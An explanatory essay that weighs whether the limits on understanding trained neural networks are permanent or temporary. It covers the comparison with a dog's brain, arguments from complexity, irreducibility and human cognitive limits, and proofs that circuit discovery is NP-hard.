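# Whether the Limits on Understanding Trained Neural Networks Are Permanent or Temporary

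## The comparison with a dog's brain, and what it would mean to understand a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Engineers choose the layout of the units and a set of examples, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the connections until the outputs are correct, so no programmer writes the rules that turn the input into the output. These networks recognise faces, translate languages and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

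Researchers disagree about how well people can understand what happens inside a trained neural network. Some think the limits are permanent, and that a trained network is as inaccessible to us as a dog's brain. Others attribute the limits to poor tools and a young field, and expect networks to prove far easier to explain than any brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the parts and steps inside it.

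### What training produces

Engineers call a network's units neurons, after the nerve cells of animals. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to other neurons. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.2, with weights of 2 and −3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A common rule keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.4. With a second weight of −6, the sum would be −0.2 and the activation zero.

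Neurons are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score for each possible label. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian, has more than 60 million weights, as Aaron Bornstein reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016).

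Training finds those weights. They start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. The program compares its output for a photograph with the correct label and computes a single number that measures the error. It then uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this for many photographs. This procedure, called gradient descent, never specifies what any particular neuron should respond to.

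The makers of a network therefore know a good deal about it. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges lists the mathematics, the training procedure and the objective, all of which somebody had to write down before the program could run. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, say that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Anyone with the file can print every weight and record every activation. But Lillicrap and Kording add that nobody they know can say how such a network sorts cats from dogs, except by pointing at the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares making a network to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis, he notes, but cannot foresee the plant's exact shape.

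Some researchers deny that networks are mysterious at all. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that we know a network's mechanism because people designed and built it, and that we also know its purpose and the function it has to approximate. They question why thousands of units should be puzzling if one is not. The computer scientist Robin Hill likewise called deep learning a "white box" in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM.

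The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information, and his distinction helps clarify this disagreement. The computational level covers what problem the system solves. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and what steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a machine that adds 27 and 15 might add column by column and carry the one, count upwards from 27, or look up the answer in a stored table. Every method gives 42, and the same chip could run any of them, so knowing the task and the chip is not enough to identify the algorithm.

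For an image classifier, Guest and colleagues are right about the task and the arithmetic. The gap in our understanding is at Marr's algorithmic level, which covers what properties of the picture the activations represent and how later layers combine them. Understanding a single neuron does not explain this. A neuron only applies a fixed rule to the weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, although two layers of neurons can. With enough neurons, a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Two networks with the same kind of neuron in the same layout can do quite different things when only their weights differ, and those weights are learned in training rather than written by a person.

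Hill's post also notes that a good algorithmic description might exist but not use the concepts we use. A network that recognises dogs need not contain a neuron for "wet nose", since training doesn't require one. People may themselves recognise dogs by the gait or the tilt of the head, while believing that they go by nose, ears and fur.

### The argument from the dog's brain

The comparison with a dog can serve as an argument that networks will stay closed to us:

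1. A trained network resembles a dog's brain in the ways that matter for understanding. Both contain a vast number of simple units, experience sets the strengths of the connections, and no designer wrote down the steps.
2. Nobody can understand a dog's brain.
3. So nobody can understand a trained network.

This is a general form of argument with no standard author. The engineer Robert Lucky came close to it in a January 2018 column for IEEE Spectrum. Lucky wrote that the inside of a deep network was a reminder of Lucky's dog, whose model of the world, formed from sights, sounds and smells, is "unknowable to us" although it seems to share something with our own. But Lucky claimed only that we "don't always understand" what is inside the network, and ended by saying that the technology is moving fast. The psychologist Miller, of the University of California, San Diego, used the same comparison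 for a different purpose in October 2026. In *If You Want to Understand AI, Get a Dog*, in the Hindustan Times, Miller warns that dogs and chatbots both seem to think like us because people shaped them to be easy to read. Miller proposes studying AI systems as biologists study animal behaviour, which assumes that there is something to learn. Neither writer concludes that the limit is permanent.

The argument depends largely on what "can" means in the statement about dogs' brains. If it means that nobody can explain a dog's brain today, the conclusion is only that nobody can explain a network today, which few would dispute. To conclude that the limit is permanent for networks, one would need a separate reason to think it is permanent for dogs' brains.

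One objection to the comparison is that brains are not so obscure. Tal Yarkoni's 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, described as "mysterian" the common claim that we understand very little of what either brains or artificial networks have learned, and called it surprising and troubling. A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* (an LLM, or large language model, is a network that produces text), points to researchers who have erased selected memories in animals and decoded where an animal will go next. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong, expresses surprise at how well attempts to read brains have gone, given how much harder brains are to study than networks. The history of psychology also offers a warning against treating the brain as unknowable. According to Wired's *Soon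 We Won't Program Computers. We'll Train Them Like Dogs* (2016), most experimental psychologists before the computer took the brain for an unknowable black box and studied only stimulus and response. They dominated their field for four decades, until a rival group in the mid-1950s began to treat the mind as something one could investigate.

The other reply is to dispute the resemblance without conceding anything about brains. Networks are far easier to examine, and Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives the fullest list of reasons. Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, writes that a researcher can record every neuron in a network for millions of inputs, without noise, and the neurons will be unchanged the next day. Neuroscientists struggle to map which nerve cells connect to which, and even a finished map would not give the strength of each connection,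 whereas researchers can read every weight in a network. They can also switch off any neuron or rewrite a single connection. They can build an image from random static, step by step, to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible, which helps to separate what the neuron responds to from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Laboratories all over the world can study the same network, whereas each animal has its own brain and eventually dies.

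A network can also have far fewer distinct neurons to study than a brain. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million nerve cells. Because the design of InceptionV1, an image classifier, forces many neurons to share the same weights, Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early layers, few enough for a person to study one at a time.

Either reply, if it succeeds, defeats the argument without showing that networks can be understood. Lillicrap and Kording had complete access to the networks they wrote about and agreed that a network must be far easier to understand than a human brain, yet they found no one who could explain one. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) reports a conference talk that year in which Olah told neuroscientists that if we cannot work out language models, we probably cannot work out the brain either.

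### Four meanings of "understand"

Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Nautilus reports that when a panel at a 2016 machine-learning workshop tried to define "interpretability", there were as many answers as panellists. "Understanding" can refer to at least four different achievements, and even in a simple case someone can achieve some of them without the others. One such case compares a dog that has learned to sit on command with an image classifier that has learned to pick out photographs of dogs.

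A dog's owner can confidently predict that it will sit when told to, without knowing anything about nerve cells. People predict one another in the same way. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, note that we cannot inspect each other's brains, so we ask for reasons, test replies and check for consistency. Similarly, the makers of an image classifier can run it on 10,000 new photographs, count the mistakes and predict its error rate on similar ones.

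Forecasts of this sort hold only while conditions stay the same. *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American article by a former animal trainer, describes how a dog might hear the oven buzzer every time its owner says "sit". The buzzer then becomes part of the signal, and an owner who hasn't noticed may be baffled by what the dog does in another house. Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech found the same problem in a network that answered questions about pictures about as well as the best humans. The group checked which parts of each image the network used. Asked whether a window had drapes, it started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if there was a bed, without examining the window, because windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms in its training pictures.

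**Giving the mechanism** for the dog would mean describing what happens between its hearing the word and bending its legs: which cells respond to "sit", how their activity connects with past rewards, and how it sets off the movement. For the classifier, it would mean describing which neurons respond to which parts of the picture and how the weights combine their responses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives such an account of part of an image classifier, including a detector for dogs' heads, based on the connections between neurons. Knowing the mechanism would reveal the role of the buzzer or the bed before either caused a surprise.

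Understanding a network can mean having an account of it that one person can hold in mind. For a dog, "The dog sits because sitting after that word has brought it treats" is such an account. It is true and useful, but it leaves out nearly everything that happens in the brain. A complete list of AlexNet's weights and operations leaves out nothing, but nobody can take it in. Gyges reports the same difficulty in tracing what a language model does, where a summary usually turns out either uninformative or still too long. An explanation must therefore be faithful as well as short, meaning that it matches what the system computes and does not merely sound plausible.

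**Altering behaviour reliably.** A trainer can teach the dog to sit and can usually teach it to stop, though a Gresham College (2026) lecture on AI pointed out that a well-trained dog may still chase a squirrel. The classifier's makers can train it further on photographs that it gets wrong, or switch off a neuron and see which labels change. None of this requires knowing much about the mechanism. Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) recalls that for a long time people knew that steam engines worked without knowing how. Thermodynamics came out of the effort to explain them. It is just as common to understand something without being able to control it, as when an astronomer can fully explain an eclipse but can't stop it.

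The claim that nobody can understand a dog's brain is false if understanding means prediction, since owners routinely predict what their dogs will do. It is partly false if understanding means control, and true at present if it means knowing the complete mechanism, from sound to movement, for everything the dog does. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* draws similar distinctions. According to the essay, researchers can find internal activity that tracks the outside world, and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing it, but cannot explain outcomes as crisply as we explain how a key starts an engine. The essay adds that the answer to whether we can understand them should probably be the same for brains and language models. The dog's-brain argument relies on this same resemblance, which here supports moderate optimism about understanding both.

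### Four kinds of limit

The obstacles to an explanation matter as much as the kind of explanation one wants. Some obstacles are permanent and others might be gone in a few years, but a failed attempt looks much the same in either case.

A limit of logic exists where a proof rules out any general method for answering a question, however long the method runs. The best-known example is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Such limits are permanent, but they hardly apply to a single image classifier. A classifier is finite, so one could in principle run it on every possible picture and write down the results.

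In practice nobody could finish. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10^362,500 possible versions, and every extra pixel multiplies that number by almost 17 million. The limit here is computing time. Faster machines will remove such a limit if the task is merely long, but no foreseeable machine will if the time needed multiplies with each small increase in size. In that case the limit might as well be one of logic, unless somebody finds a shortcut. Shortcuts are common in mathematics, but they may not always exist. Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, argues that even someone with perfect information cannot predict certain complex systems without doing all the work the systems themselves would do, and suspects that networks will remain "fundamentally inscrutable to human reason".

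Human cognitive capacity sets a different limit. A correct and complete answer may already be stored on a disk but be too long for anyone to absorb. Reading out AlexNet's weights at one per second, nonstop, would take nearly two years, and the listener would not understand the network any better. Human memory and attention will not improve much, but the amount each person has to hold in mind can shrink, because a good new concept can stand in for thousands of details and a team can divide up what no member could learn alone. Whether this limit is temporary therefore depends partly on whether the network has a short and faithful description.

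The limits of present tools are the most clearly temporary. Amodei treats the opacity of networks as this kind of limit in his essay, and bets that reliable methods for diagnosing problems inside advanced models will arrive within five to ten years of 2025. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, went further in October 2026 and blamed the apparent opacity largely on bad tools and a failure of imagination (*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Hindustan Times).

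Much of the difficulty in understanding a dog's brain comes from the limits of our tools. Nobody can record every cell at once or measure the strength of every connection, but researchers can do both in a trained network. The brain and the network may still share another difficulty, which is that they could contain so much learned detail that no shorter description would be adequate. An argument for a permanent limit has to rest on that possibility, and the comparison with a dog adds little to it.

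## Arguments that the limit is permanent, and the replies

Several writers have argued that nobody will ever fully explain a large trained network. Some point to how complex systems behave, or to how much a network has learned. Others point to processes that nobody can predict without running them, or to the limited capacity of the human mind. All these arguments are informal, unlike the theorems that computer scientists have proved about explaining networks.

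### Complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the argument from complexity in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). It has four steps:

1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with countless weak connections between them, and some of its properties appear only when there are enough parts.
2. Scientists do not explain such systems by following the parts one at a time. Meteorologists do not trace the molecules of the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each nerve cell contributed.
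3. A modern network is a complex system.
4. So tracing a network's behaviour through its neurons and connections will probably not explain it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that researchers can often remove entire layers from a model without changing its overall behaviour much. They take this to mean that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. They also compare networks with people, who struggle to explain their own reasoning. A driver who picked one parking space over the next, for example, often cannot say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. They therefore think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a network that is now about as complex as a person.

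However, Hendrycks and Hiscott object to one way of explaining networks and recommend another. They favour representation engineering, a top-down technique that starts with patterns of activity across many neurons. In a typical experiment, researchers give a language model pairs of instructions that differ in one respect, such as whether to tell the truth or lie, and record the activations for each. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a pattern associated with honesty. Researchers can then look for this pattern while the model answers new questions, or add it to the activations and check whether the answers become more truthful. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

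Representation engineering can teach researchers something about how a model represents honesty, which is knowledge at Marr's algorithmic level. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes deep learning models as inscrutable at that level and treats their behaviour as more promising to study, since people can at least observe and measure it. The results of representation engineering are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim of inscrutability.

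Complexity also doesn't always rule out an explanation in terms of small parts. The physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) recalls the 1972 essay "More Is Different", in which Philip Anderson argued that it is a fundamental problem to work out how surprising large-scale properties emerge from many simple elements. Condensed matter physics studies such questions, including why metals conduct electricity and how water molecules produce wetness. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a heated gas, but they can explain that its pressure rises because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder.

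Lillicrap and Kording doubt that averages can describe brains as well as they describe gases. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of what happened to them, so an average leaves out nothing important. Each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of events as far back as the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network aren't interchangeable either, since swapping two of them at random will usually do some damage. A few averages are therefore unlikely to describe a network as well as temperature and pressure describe a gas.

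There are many levels of description between single neurons and overall averages, and the difficulty may lie in finding the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be true but useless to someone who asks how a differential works, because they want to hear about the gears. Yudkowsky and Soares say researchers understand the equivalent of the atoms in neural networks but have yet to find most of the gears.

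The argument from complexity gives good reason to doubt that the neuron is the right unit of analysis, and methods that start from neurons and circuits may never scale up. That would be a limit on those methods, not necessarily on understanding in general. Even the evidence about missing layers is weaker than it looks, because a part can be explained whether or not the system can work without it. Engineers can explain what each engine on an airliner does, although the plane can fly with one engine out.

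### Explanations too long to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that an adequate explanation would be too long for anyone to use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, about a billion times the kilobyte or so that a paragraph takes up. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about spotting pedestrians in images. If simple rules could do it, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

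People can miss a simple rule for a long time, though. Greek geometers were studying the ellipse well before 200 BC, and astronomers had been recording the planets for even longer. Nobody worked out that planets move in ellipses until the early 1600s, when Johannes Kepler analysed Tycho Brahe's measurements. Researchers can also take apart a trained network that already works, whereas the programmers who tried to write rules by hand had no working solution to study. Still, Hinton is probably right that no simple rule identifies pedestrians, since they may be half hidden, bent over or pushing a bicycle.

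Lillicrap and Kording introduce a more careful version of the argument with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Go has roughly 10^1,600 reasonably likely games, and nobody has found a compact way to evaluate a position. Books of advice on Go have largely failed to capture the game, because however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. A network that plays Go well has to reflect all this detail.

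The same applies to recognising objects. Engineers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But according to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers in 2019 still could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is 600 times fewer than AlexNet has, but still too many for a person to read.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to understand because the world they learn about contains so many separate facts. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so each has to be learned separately, and people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object. The code that trains a network is short because it contains none of these facts. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we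 understand a network best through its layout, its objective and its learning rule. They advise neuroscientists to take the same approach to brains, and to study how a brain learns before studying what it has learned.

The argument about length is convincing, but it shows a limit on understanding only if people need a compact description of the whole. Lillicrap and Kording believe that they do, at least so far, but biologists and programmers often manage without one. The human genome has about three billion letters and can't be condensed into a paragraph. A biologist who wants to know about haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, can still look up its genes and read how a change to one letter causes sickle-cell disease. Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, has tens of millions of lines of code. No programmer knows them all, but one who wants to find out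 how Linux saves a file can follow the relevant functions and ignore nearly everything else. Both the genome and Linux are explained in layers, with a brief overview first and details for those who need them.

Looking things up in this way works only if people can understand one part without understanding the rest. Programmers try to keep the parts of a program separate. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it. Ordinary training does not aim for this separation. Dean Ball explains in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that the world contains far more separate pieces of information than a model has weights, so the model has to compress them, and one neuron may end up representing several unrelated concepts. The network's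 length will be a serious obstacle unless researchers can untangle these concepts, in which case people may be able to use it like a very large reference work. Researchers can't tell from the network's size whether this is possible, so only experiments can settle the question.

Shortness is also a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

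Lillicrap and Kording object that a compact middle-level description of a network would be inadequate because nobody could use it to recognise pictures. But a description can explain a skill without giving the reader that skill. A person can understand how a dictionary works, and find any word in it, without knowing what most of the words mean. Similarly, an account of how a network builds shapes out of edges and compares them with what it has learned could explain how it recognises a balloon, without listing everything it has learned about balloons.

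They do not rule out such an account, and write that there may one day be an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do. Their test for it is demanding, since programmers should be able to use the language to write a powerful network directly, without training. They also consider the possibility that understanding is impossible and that somebody will find a way to prove it.

Rare cases are a harder problem for the optimists. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a network's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that a summary will leave these out. Dangerous failures often happen in such situations. A reference work can list exceptions, but its reader has to know what to look up. A partial account can't assure anyone that a network will never behave dangerously, because it may leave out the dangerous case. A feeling of understanding doesn't provide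 that assurance either. According to research cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, people trusted explanations of AI decisions about equally whether the explanations were real or placebos with no useful information.

### Systems that one can only run

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. Ball suspects that neural networks allow no such shortcut. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who developed the idea, calls such systems computationally irreducible.

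Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of black and white squares and uses each row to produce the one below. If a square and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the square below copies the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. A single black square on a white background produces three black squares in the next row, then two black, two white and one black in the row after that. The left side of the pattern develops some regular stripes, but the colours down the middle look random. Wolfram suspects that nobody can find the colour of the middle square in the millionth row much faster than by working through the rows before it, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

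The passages from Wolfram in Ball's essay apply this idea to neural networks:

1. Training looks for whatever works and does not require the result to be understandable.
2. Irreducible processes can do powerful things, so training will often end up using them.
3. An irreducible process has no simpler description that would explain why it works.
4. So we can trace every step of a trained network, but we should not expect a high-level account of why it succeeds.

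Wolfram adds that if engineers insisted on networks they could understand, they would probably lose the abilities that make networks useful. Ball infers that if Wolfram is right, there is a trade-off between how powerful a network can be and how well people can interpret it.

Part of the reply is that someone can know how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. Anyone who has read the rule for the coloured squares knows the whole mechanism, even if they don't know what the millionth row looks like. Meteorologists can explain how a thunderstorm forms but can't say whether there will be one over a particular town a month from now. The converse also holds, since a dog's owner can predict the dog's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it.

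For many networks, irreducibility is hardly an obstacle to prediction either. An image classifier labels a photograph in a fraction of a second, so anyone can find out its answer by running it. An AI agent that works for days in changing surroundings is harder to predict, because a faithful prediction would have to simulate the surroundings too. Broader forecasts may still be possible, just as a forester usually can't tell which seedling will fill a gap in the trees but can estimate what mixture of species the forest will have. Ball expects engineers to make AI systems fairly predictable, and perhaps very predictable, but never perfectly so.

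This does not fully answer Wolfram, whose claim is about explanation as well as prediction. Knowing the rule for the squares doesn't tell us why the middle column looks random, and Wolfram thinks that knowing all of a network's weights leaves us in much the same position. A better reply is that a network that correctly labels photographs it wasn't trained on must be using some regularity in them, and any regularity makes a shorter description possible. Researchers have trained other networks on random data, which has no pattern to carry over. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that these networks, by contrast, may memorise their examples but never learn to generalise, that is, to handle new cases correctly.

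That makes it unlikely that a successful network is completely irreducible, but it doesn't settle how much of the network's working is regular and how much consists of odd details that happen to help. Wolfram's claim that understandable networks could not have achieved as much is a conjecture that he says seems likely.

### Limits of the human mind

Ball takes the idea of an order that nobody designed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his psychology book *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek argued that the human brain can never fully explain itself. He held that to explain something is to classify it, and that whatever does the classifying must be more complex than the things it classifies. A machine that sorts coins needs a separate response for each kind of coin, and a machine that sorted coin-sorting machines would need even more responses. If so, no mind can fully explain anything as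 complex as itself.

If Hayek's principle is right, humans cannot completely explain the human brain, but the principle does not rule out explaining a dog's. A dog's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has roughly half a billion nerve cells, while a human's has about 16 billion. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with AlexNet's 60 million weights, and even a model with a trillion weights has a hundred times fewer than the brain has connections. Counting connections is a crude way to measure complexity, but by that measure Hayek's principle does not rule out understanding any of these networks, though it could rule out understanding much larger ones in the future.

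Hayek's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because he allowed that we can explain the principle on which a thing works even when we can't account for each detail. Most of science consists of such explanations. People also use notes, computers and colleagues, whereas the argument treats the mind as though it worked alone, with everything in view at once. A small computer with enough storage can simulate a much larger one by doing a little at a time, although simulating a machine is not the same as understanding it.

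The philosopher Colin McGinn suggested a different kind of barrier in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of it. A rat, for example, can never understand prime numbers. McGinn argued that people are in this position with consciousness. He thought some natural property of the brain must produce it, but that neither introspection nor examining the brain can give us a concept that would connect the brain to experience.

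McGinn's reasons do not apply to the ordinary workings of a network. Explaining how an image classifier sorts photographs means relating its inputs, activations and outputs, which are all numbers that anyone can inspect. The explanation does not have to connect those numbers to private experience, even if some AI systems turn out to be conscious. The general idea of cognitive closure does apply, because a network might rely on concepts that no human could form. But the possibility that such concepts may exist is not evidence that any particular network uses them.

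Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, took a pessimistic view in an October 2024 talk organised by the Future of Life Institute. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might find some interesting clues. The remark does not include those reasons, so it is an expert's opinion rather than an argument that can be checked. Bengio hoped instead for AI whose process for reaching an answer divides into parts that people can interpret. This suggests he meant a limit on understanding current networks, since a general limit on human understanding would apply to other designs as well.

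### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to state precisely what an optimist must believe. They sort a network's concepts into those people already know, those people could learn with effort and good explanations, and "alien concepts", which could not be translated into anything a human could understand. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, the attempt to explain it will fail.

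Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that this does not happen. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. The idea resembles the well-known result that a computer with only a few simple operations can imitate any other computer, given enough memory and time. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that explanation is similarly universal, so a mind that can understand some explanations can in principle understand them all.

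Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture. They offer no arguments that it is true, and they leave it to others to define the "suitable kind" of intelligence and to say how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle. Optimists therefore have to assume the principle, but it gives them no independent reason for optimism.

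They give stronger support to a more modest claim, that there is something inside a network to explain. By their definition, an explanation is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, so correct outputs are not enough. Researchers can check this match, so experiments can show that an explanation is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that no single method will find the best explanation for every network and every purpose, and that an account of one model may not explain the behavior of a product built from several models and other software. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision." An engineer who wants to correct a common mistake needs less detail than one who wants to guarantee that a network will never make it. A network might therefore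 be explainable at the level of detail most people need, even if its finest details can never be explained.

Optimists can also accept Lillicrap and Kording's premise that the world is complicated and draw the opposite conclusion. A language model has to deal with chess, penguins and tax law, so any system that predicted text equally well, neural network or not, would have to contain as much detail. On this view, the difficulty comes from the subject matter. But people do understand these subjects, one at a time, and they might come to understand a model's knowledge of them in the same way.

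This argument depends on two conjectures. The first is that every equally capable system would be as hard to understand, which nobody can test without building such a system by other means. Deep Blue played superb chess and people could still understand how it worked, but it did only one thing, so it is weak evidence about systems with much wider abilities. The second conjecture is that a network's internal organisation follows its subject matter closely enough for people to study it one topic at a time. If unrelated concepts share the same neurons, the network adds a difficulty that the subject matter does not have.

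Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in 2026 that people need enough insight to oversee AI systems, not an understanding of every weight (reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*). They consider even partial understanding useful if it helps people notice a risk early. They want researchers to study how groups of AI systems communicate, and to encourage forms of communication that people can follow. They also propose that AI systems used to help develop other systems should produce explanations that people can examine.

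Horvitz and West are optimistic, but they warn that time is limited because AI systems now help design and improve other AI systems, a cycle that can move faster than human understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. They find it hard to see how it could catch up at the present pace, because each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last. Both pairs of writers worry that researchers may eventually explain each network, but only after newer and more complicated ones have replaced it. Neither pair claims that any particular network is impossible to understand.

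## What mathematical proofs say about explaining networks

Some informal arguments for a permanent limit have mathematical counterparts. Computer scientists have proved that no fast general method can answer certain questions about networks, and that a perfect explanation of a system can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same thing. Sceptics also cite an older theorem that no program can check the behaviour of all other programs. How much these results matter for a real network depends on the exact definitions in the proofs.

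### Searching for a small circuit

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" and a researcher wants to know which neurons were responsible. The researcher might start by looking for a small circuit that gives the same answer without the rest of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how much computing this search requires.

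These proofs concern networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and the output is 0 or 1. A circuit is any subset of the neurons, together with the connections between them. A circuit C is sufficient for a network M on an input x if C(x) = M(x), meaning that the circuit produces the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. The local question is whether any circuit of at most u neurons is sufficient on one particular input, and the global question is whether a single circuit of that size is sufficient on every possible input.

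Even a small network has too many possible circuits to test them all. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need more than eight million years. For 20 neurons, the number rises to about 3.4 × 10^41.

A cleverer method might skip nearly all of these. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is only 10,000, whereas 2^n is about 10^30. Many puzzles, such as large sudokus, have solutions that are quick to check but seem to take far longer to find. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up a class called NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method,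 and the proofs about circuits assume this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that both the local and the global question are NP-hard. One of their proofs starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding, from a list of party guests and who knows whom, whether k of the guests all know one another. They build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, and two more for the input and output. Each pair neuron needs the neurons of both its guests, and the output needs k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons, which is the number of pairs among k people. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when k of the guests all know one another. For four guests, that makes 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits could therefore be used to find such groups quickly, and so to solve every other problem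 in NP quickly.

Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help much. Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. If a method never exceeded the minimum by more than five neurons, one could run it on six linked copies of a network. At least one copy would have no extra neurons, which would give the smallest circuit for the original network. They also rule out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, although that theorem alone doesn't rule out a fast method that always stays within, for example, twice the minimum. Under further conjectures, they rule out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases or that are right with high probability.

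### Hard questions and easy ones

Researchers might want to find other kinds of circuit in a network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) covers many of them. The table gives the main results.

| Question about a network | Fast general method? |
|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on one input? | No |
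| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the same output on every input? | No, and even harder |
| Would removing at most u neurons change the output on one input? | No |
| Would copying in at most k activations from a second input produce the second input's output? | No |
| How many sufficient circuits does the network have? | No |
| Which neurons respond strongly to all of these pictures and to none of those? | Yes |
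| What is one sufficient circuit, of any size, with at least one neuron it can't do without? | Yes |

The hard questions stay hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the growth in computing time doesn't depend only on quantities that engineers could keep small, such as the number of layers or the largest weight. Language models contain networks of this kind, so the results are relevant to them too.

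To check a proposed circuit for one photograph, a researcher runs the circuit and the network on it and compares the outputs. Checking the circuit for all photographs this way would take more runs than any computer could complete. In this global case, even checking an answer is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains what researchers call interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the network on a set of test examples but fails on inputs of a different kind.

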